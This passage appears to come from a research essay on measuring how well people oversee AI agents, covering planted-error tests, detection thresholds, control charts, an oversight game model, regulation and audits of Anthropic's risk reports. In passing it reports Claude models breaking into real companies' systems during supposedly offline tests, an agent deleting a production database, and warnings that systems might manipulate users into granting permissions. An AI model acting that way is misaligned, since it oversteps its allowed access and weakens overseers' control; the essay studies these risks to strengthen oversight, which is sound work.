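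Lagging indicators are more useful with better records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes randomly sampling AI-generated work and recording the kind of review each item received, any fault in it, how serious the fault was and when it was found. Bodkin and colleagues object that this is still backward-looking and doesn't specify when a company has automated too much. Both points are fair, but developers can use the records to check the leading indicators. If a team catches more planted errors each quarter while customers report more real ones, the planted errors have probably become too easy or too familiar.

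The argument for calling the other indicators "leading" is mostly logical. A team that catches fewer planted errors will presumably let through more real ones, but none of the experiments followed teams for long enough to count the resulting incidents. An organisation that recorded both the indicators and its incidents for a few years could test whether the indicators predict incidents.

### Why people's own ratings are weak evidence

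Developers can easily ask users whether they are satisfied or feel in control, but users can't report errors they didn't notice. In Dissanayake's study, participants who left a silent defect in place rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their confidence stayed high in the second half of the session, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed.

Better design can raise confidence without improving oversight. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a new display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. Saving time is useful, but a developer who tracked only confidence would have concluded that oversight had improved. The same problem arose with Yan's participants, who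 felt in control under every permission design, and with the Claude users who gave good ratings to conversations that might have distorted their beliefs.

Dissanayake and colleagues got somewhat better results when they asked people how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. Among the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, the average thoroughness rating was 0.93 points higher for the task in which they caught it. Comparing ratings between people was not very informative, because people use the scale differently. A team could therefore ask "Did you check this more or less carefully than usual?" and compare each answer with that person's earlier ones. The answers would probably stop being useful as soon as they affected anyone's pay.

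### Deception, cost, privacy and gaming

Planted tests deceive staff, who may reasonably resent discovering one without warning. The organisation should tell them in advance that tests will occur, though not when, and reveal each test as soon as the person has responded. Airport screeners work under such a system. The warning may make staff more careful in general, but that is no drawback if they can't tell which items are tests. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

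The test must also be harmless if the reviewer fails it, as it was in Anthropic's experiment. A developer who plants a bug in code needs to prevent anyone from merging it.

Revealing a test may briefly sharpen people's attention, which would distort the next result. Dissanayake's participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the difference suggests leaving some ordinary work between tests. It also gives little reason to expect that an occasional planted error will keep people alert for long.

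Twelve tests a quarter, at five minutes each, would also take an hour of every reviewer's time. Writing them would take longer. If one test takes half an hour to write and can be used on three reviewers before the others hear about it, a team of ten needs 40 tests a quarter, which take 20 hours to write. That time is justified for a team whose agents can delete a production database, but probably not for one that uses them to tidy up slides.

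Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers' behaviour is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* goes further than most proposals by suggesting software that uses AI to classify what is on researchers' screens, though it recognises that this raises privacy concerns. Measuring oversight requires much less data. Developers can calculate review times from records of when each request opened and when somebody answered it. Intrusive sensors seem to add little. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded people's gaze and heart activity, and neither reliably showed who would catch a defect. Judging reviewers by their keystrokes could penalise careful work, because participants spent more of their time not typing when they caught a defect (62%) than when they missed it (43%).

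Reporting results only for teams would protect individuals, whose quarterly scores depend partly on luck. A reviewer who catches half of all planted errors in the long run will catch three or fewer out of twelve about 7% of the time. In a team of ten such reviewers, there is a 53% chance that at least one scores that low in a given quarter, so a manager who disciplined the worst scorer would often be punishing bad luck. Bodkin and colleagues want failed comprehension audits to have no effect on performance reviews, and the same rule makes sense here. Team averages don't show whether everyone is slipping or only a few people are, so individuals should be able to see their own results privately.

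The remaining objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target. Reviewers can leave a window open to lengthen their review times, or refuse anything unusual to catch more planted errors. Managers can plant errors that nobody could miss. No indicator is immune, but an organisation can pair indicators so that cheating on one shows up in another. For example, refusing everything unusual raises the false rejection rate, and long review times with no improvement in detection suggest that people are waiting rather than reading. An outside auditor can also keep some of the planted tests secret from the managers of the teams being tested.

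Gaming will be worst where money depends on the score. An organisation that wants trustworthy numbers should avoid tying bonuses to them, and should expect them to become less reliable if customers or regulators start ranking companies by detection rate.

### An invented example: ten people and their coding agents

The team and numbers in this example are invented. Ten developers supervise coding agents that ask permission for risky changes. The agents become more productive between the first quarter and the second, but the team doesn't get more time for review.

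| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Hours spent reviewing them | 250 | 250 |
| **Approval rate** | **97%** | **97%** |
| Planted bad requests refused | 72 of 120 (60%) | 42 of 120 (35%) |
| Good requests refused | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Planted requests answered in less than the minimum reading time | 24 of 120 (20%) | 74 of 120 (62%) |
| Faults found in a test without AI | 140 of 200 (70%) | 116 of 200 (58%) |
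| Serious incidents | 0 | 0 |
| Average answer to "I feel in control" (out of 5) | 4.2 | 4.3 |

The detection rate has fallen by 25 percentage points, but a manager who looked only at approvals, incidents and the survey would see nothing wrong. A standard calculation gives a probable range of 13 to 37 points for the true fall, though the range should be somewhat wider because each person took several tests.

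Suppose that 1% of the ordinary requests were bad, though the team can't know the true share. If the team caught real errors as often as planted ones, it approved 20 bad requests in the first quarter and 52 in the second. The approval rate stayed the same because the team also refused a slightly larger share of the good requests, which offset the drop in refusals of bad ones.

Splitting the planted tests by review time helps to explain the fall:

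| Planted bad requests refused | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer took at least the minimum reading time | 69 of 96 (72%) | 33 of 46 (72%) |
| Reviewer took less | 3 of 24 (13%) | 9 of 74 (12%) |

Reviewers who took enough time caught as many errors as before. The whole decline in detection comes from the larger number of rushed reviews, which fits a team that received 60% more requests and had the same 250 hours to review them. This doesn't prove that rushing caused the decline, because reviewers may slow down when something already looks suspicious. To test the explanation, the team could guarantee a set amount of review time for randomly chosen requests and see whether detection recovers.

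The result without AI is less certain. The team's score fell by 12 points, but suppose a similar team without agents fell by 2 points on the same tests. The difference is then 10 points, and with 200 faults per team each quarter, its plausible range runs from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 3. The developers may be losing skill, or they may have scored poorly by chance. More tests would help settle this, but there is already enough evidence to act on the shortage of review time. If skill is fading, extra review time will restore less of the detection rate each quarter.

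## Setting thresholds and deciding what follows when one is crossed

The hypothetical team's detection rate fell from 60% to 35%, but these figures don't show whether even 60% was good enough. To decide that, the team needs a threshold, meaning a level at which it must respond in a specified way. One way to set the threshold is to start from how much harm the organisation can tolerate.

### From tolerable harm to a detection rate

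Suppose an agent takes *N* actions a week, a share *p* of them are dangerous, and reviewers catch a share *h* of the dangerous ones. Then *N·p*·(1 − *h*) dangerous actions slip through each week. If the organisation can tolerate *T* of them, its reviewers need:

**required detection rate = 1 − T / (N·p)**

If the agent proposes 10,000 actions a week and 0.1% are dangerous, reviewers must catch 90% of the ten dangerous actions to let through only one a week on average. If they caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, they would let through about 8.6 on average. Even reviewers who catch 90% in the long run will let through two or more in about a quarter of weeks.

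The required rate depends heavily on the circumstances:

| Change to the example | Dangerous actions that count, per week | Tolerable number per week | Required detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| Dangerous actions are three times as common | 30 | 1 | 97% |
| Dangerous actions are ten times rarer | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Staff can undo 80% of them before they do harm | 2 | 1 | 50% |
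| An automatic check blocks 89% of them first | 1.1 | 1 | 9% |
| Only one of the ten could destroy customer data, and the company can tolerate that once in two years | 1 | about 0.01 | 99% |

The last row shows why each level of severity needs its own threshold. Reviewers could catch nine of the ten dangerous actions every week and still miss the one that destroys customer data. No group of people tested with AI agents has come near a 99% catch rate, so a company that needs one shouldn't rely on human review to prevent that kind of loss.

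Being able to undo an action lowers the required rate only if someone notices the damage in time to undo it. An organisation should therefore count an action as reversible only after its staff have undone a similar one in a drill.

The row with the automatic check assumes that people catch problems the check misses at the same rate as other problems. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of the commands that its classifier had allowed, below the 9% required here.

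Choosing *T* is a judgement about values, and the formula doesn't help with it. A developer can decide how many mistakes to tolerate on a personal website. But when an agency's software accuses people of fraud, its mistakes harm those people, so the agency's staff shouldn't choose *T* alone.

### Why the share of dangerous actions is hard to know

Measuring *p* requires finding the dangerous actions, including those that every earlier check missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how difficult this can be. Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline simulations, after a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet. Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. The agent had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests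 with internet access, which staff found in August while preparing files for an outside evaluator. That set contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other incident as severe. That is reassuring, but the scan would have missed any kind of incident that the first stage or Claude tends to overlook.

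Even a complete count of incidents should be divided by the number of runs in which an incident was possible. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million runs is about one in 120 million. The first rate is more informative about agents with internet access, because most of the 481 million runs probably had no opportunity to break into anything.

A company can also estimate *p* by having experts examine a random sample of actions. If they find nothing dangerous among 3,000, the company can be about 95% confident that the share is below 0.1%. At two minutes per action, the review takes 100 hours. It works only if the experts notice dangerous actions more reliably than the usual reviewers do, and the company would have to repeat it after each major change to the agent or its tasks. Until the company has a good estimate, it can calculate the required detection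 rate for a range of plausible values of *p* and plan for the highest rate.

### How many planted tests are enough

Suppose a team catches 45 of 50 planted errors. Its score is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 79% to 96%. In the original example, this means that between about one dangerous action every two weeks and two a week might be getting through.

If a team's true detection rate is 95%, the team needs about 240 tests to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 90%. Ten people who each take 12 tests a quarter would need half a year, and three people would need 20 months. The team would actually need somewhat more tests, because each person takes several. If the true rate is 90%, no number of tests will reliably show that it exceeds 90%.

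A shortcut is to require 29 tests in a row without a miss. A team with a detection rate of 90% or lower would pass at most about 5% of the time. But a team that catches 95% would pass only about 23% of the time, so most teams that good would fail.

The organisation therefore has to decide in advance what to do when the interval includes the threshold. For actions that could do serious damage, it should require the lower end of the interval to meet the threshold before it relies on human review. For minor actions, it can let the work continue while it collects more results. If nobody settles this beforehand, a manager with a deadline will probably treat an uncertain result as a pass.

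### Spotting a slow decline

A single quarter's score is too uncertain to reveal a small drop, but a series of scores can. Factories have long used control charts for this. The evaluator plots each month's detection rate against a baseline and calculates how far chance alone would usually move it:

**lower limit = baseline − 3 × √(baseline × (1 − baseline) / tests per month)**

With a baseline of 80% and 40 tests a month, the lower limit is 61%. A team whose underlying performance hadn't changed would score below it by chance in only about 0.3% of months. A limit this strict matters when an organisation tracks many indicators. If each of eight unrelated indicators had a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, at least one would go off in about a third of months, and people would learn to ignore the alarms.

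The chart catches sudden drops well, but a team could slide from 80% to 65% without crossing the limit. A *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, can detect such a slide by adding up small shortfalls. In the invented example below, the team normally catches 32 of 40 planted errors. The evaluator allows one fewer and adds any monthly shortfall below 31 to a running total. Catching more than 31 in a month reduces the total, though never below zero, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 10.

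| Month | Planted errors caught (of 40) | Detection rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 80% | 0 |
| 2 | 31 | 78% | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 75% | 1 |
| 4 | 30 | 75% | 2 |
| 5 | 29 | 73% | 4 |
| 6 | 28 | 70% | 7 |
| 7 | 28 | 70% | **10** |

None of these months would look alarming on the ordinary chart. By a standard approximation, a team that stayed at 80% would set off the CUSUM alarm about once in ten years. A lower trigger would detect a decline sooner but produce more false alarms.

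Both charts require a fixed baseline. If the evaluator recalculates it each quarter from recent results, a slow decline will lower the baseline too, and the alarm may never sound.

### A fixed floor or a fall from baseline

The 90% in the first example is a fixed floor, which is tied directly to harm but is only as good as the estimate of *p*. A rule based on a fall from baseline doesn't need that estimate, because a large fall in detection is a bad sign however common dangerous actions are.

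However, a fall rule doesn't detect performance that was poor from the start. The invented team could have stayed at 60% for years, letting through 40% of dangerous requests, without triggering the rule. A floor can miss a large decline, since a team that falls from 99% to 91% still passes a 90% floor even though it now misses nine times as many errors.

It makes sense to use both the floor and the baseline, but for different decisions. Performance below the floor should limit what the agent may do, while a drop from baseline should start an investigation. Rules that require pilots to have recent flying experience set a third type of threshold, which is easier to enforce because it counts practice instead of measuring performance.

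### Matching the response to the cause

A low detection rate doesn't explain itself, and the wrong remedy can waste months. The other indicators help to narrow down the cause:

| What the indicators show | Probable cause | Response to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Detection falls during long sessions but is good at the start | Fatigue | Fewer, better-chosen prompts, and rotation of reviewers |
| Rushed approvals rise as output grows | Too much work for the hours available | Slower release of output, or more review time |
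| Scores without the AI fall compared with a similar team's | Fading skill | Regular practice with the AI off |
| Careful, skilled reviewers keep missing one kind of error | The error is hard for people to see | An automated check for that error |
| Drills show that staff can't stop or undo an action in time | Review comes too late to help | Narrower permissions |
| Detection is below the floor for severe actions | Any of these | Suspension of those actions until a retest |

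The invented team fits the second row because its review time per request fell from three minutes to less than two. It could return to three minutes by limiting the agents to 5,000 requests a quarter or by adding 150 hours of review a quarter.

The team's reviewers caught only 72% of planted errors even when they took enough time. Slowing releases might restore the old detection rate but still not raise it to 90%. If the team needs to catch at least 90%, it has to add an automated check or give its AI agents less power.

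Reducing the number of prompts or rotating reviewers may also help less than expected, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even when fresh, and Yan's participants did no better with fewer prompts. Both changes are still easy to try, but the team should measure detection again before assuming they worked. Practice with the AI off takes longer to help.

Narrower permissions work even when reviewers are inattentive. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task, a long-established rule in computer security called *least privilege*. Before granting access to a tool, the organisation should consider every action the tool makes possible. Narrower permissions lower *N·p* in the formula. If the invented company's agents have no permission to delete customer data, a tired reviewer can't approve the deletion by mistake. The drawback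 is that the agents can do less. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions, so the person reviewing an agent's work shouldn't be able to expand its permissions.

Automated checks can greatly improve detection, but somebody has to oversee them too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee their own AI systems, including in safety evaluations, and that staff may struggle to verify the resulting oversight system. To help with this, a company can run the same planted tests on the automated checker, sending it known dangerous actions and requiring a minimum score from it too.

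Suspending the agent needs the most preparation. The organisation should name the person who can order it, preferably someone not responsible for the project's deadline, and state the score at which the agent can resume work. It can often suspend one kind of action and let the agent continue the rest. It also needs people who can still do the suspended work, or managers will be reluctant to suspend the agent however low the scores fall.

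### When an agent should ask and a person should look

Choosing better prompts requires a way to decide which actions deserve a person's attention. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model this as a game between an agent and a person, with passive loss of control in mind. At each step, the agent either *plays* (acts on its own) or *asks*. The person simultaneously *trusts* or *oversees*, so the person must decide whether to pay attention before knowing whether the agent will ask.

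| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | The proposed action runs | The proposed action runs |
| **Agent asks** | The proposed action runs | The person can keep the action, replace it or shut the agent down |

The person has influence in only one of the four cases. In the bottom-left case, rubber-stamping, the agent asks and the action runs anyway.

Overman and Bayati assume that the game has a *potential*, a single function that changes by the same amount as either player's expected long-run reward when that player alone changes strategy. They also assume that deferring to the person is a burden for the agent. They then prove that if the agent gains by acting more independently, the person can't be worse off. In a second theorem, the agent and the person share a reward that penalises safety violations and each interaction. There is then a safe pair of strategies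 that uses the least oversight of any safe pair, and neither player can do better by switching alone to another safe strategy.

These guarantees hold only if the designer sets the costs and penalties so that the assumptions are true. Overman and Bayati treat the assumptions as requirements for designers to meet rather than a description of how people already behave.

The first test of the idea used a grid where an agent's usual route crossed lava that had appeared after its training. The simulated person knew nothing about the goal and, when asked, picked a random move that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask near the lava, the person learned to oversee there, and the agent reached its goal without a violation. In a more realistic test, the agent handled tasks with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, where it could let in the wrong people. The method reduced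 safety violations, but a language model simulated the person.

The model helps show where to direct attention, but it leaves out much of what makes people poor overseers. The simulated person on the grid always recognised lava, while Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands. The basic game also doesn't track the person's tiredness or fading skill, so a designer would have to add these. The person can't intervene unless the agent asks, so safety depends on the agent recognising its own risky actions, and Grigorev's agent didn't treat the deletion of his database as a special risk.

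Some simple arithmetic, which isn't part of their paper, shows how much the reviewer's ability matters. A check is worth its cost when:

**chance that the action is dangerous × detection rate × harm > cost of the check**

Suppose the harm from a dangerous action is 1,000 times the burden of a check. If the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions, the agent should ask for a check whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.11%, but if the reviewer catches only 13.6%, that threshold rises to about 0.74%. Weaker reviewers should therefore get fewer requests, and the company needs some other protection for the actions that no longer justify a check.

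### What laws and company frameworks require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats loss of control as a systemic risk that they must assess and mitigate. Barrett and colleagues quote its definition as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". People can lose that ability passively, so the wording could include a decline in oversight. But nearly all the causes that the Code lists as examples are behaviours or traits of a model, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in its goals. The Code calls for developers to define levels of risk by model capabilities. It also allows other suitable measures, so a developer could choose to add a detection rate.

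California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The loss of Grigorev's database wouldn't qualify, nor would a company's discovery that its staff had stopped reading what they approved. The law also requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds, but these thresholds are for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

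A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 defines loss of control even more narrowly. Every item in the text that Stix and colleagues quote describes something the AI system does, such as deviating from its rules or subverting shutdown.

Company frameworks have the same emphasis. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets thresholds for what models can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and improving AI. Google DeepMind committed in 2025 to assess capabilities that could help a model "undermine human control", which concerns active loss.

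Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has changed several times in 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The thresholds in Anthropic's published history of the policy concern chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research. In April, the company clarified that one threshold referred to AI doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, and it has since updated that threshold.

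*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that under the February version, Anthropic committed to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap if the research threshold was crossed, but described those goals as "no hard commitments". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the new version for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when nobody knows which response will work, but a threshold gives much less protection if the company can cross it first and then decide what it requires.

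Neither these provisions nor Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a minimum for the quality of human oversight, such as a detection rate, a review time or a share of output that people must examine.

One practical reason for the emphasis on capability is that a developer can test a model before release, while the quality of oversight depends on thousands of customers it doesn't control. This reason doesn't apply when developers use agents to write their own code, because they employ the reviewers, own the records and could plant errors to test oversight. An oversight threshold could start with this internal use. Agents would not get wider permissions inside the company until its reviewers and automated checks together met a stated minimum standard.

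### When companies assess themselves

Anthropic publishes evidence about its own oversight in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which includes sections on monitoring how its staff use AI internally and on reviews of proposed code changes. The evaluation organisation METR examined the report's argument about misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

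That reason will stop applying as models improve, so the quality of oversight will matter more. But in its review, METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

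Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they didn't test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

Self-assessment had also caused problems in an earlier report, from February, which argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report didn't adequately support this claim. Anthropic had judged the model's abilities mainly from a survey that asked 16 employees how capable it was, much as developers ask users whether they feel in control. In an updated review, METR (2026) cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

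More access helps, but it doesn't make the conclusions easy for others to check. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose the removal, and added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

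In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that auditing is premature when companies don't make claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra is writing about whether AI systems might seize control, which has no settled method of measurement. Claims about human reviewers can be much more specific. A company could state that its reviewers refuse at least 90% of a defined class of dangerous actions and no more than 3% of good ones, and let an outside auditor choose the planted tests. The auditor could publish the score without revealing the company's code.
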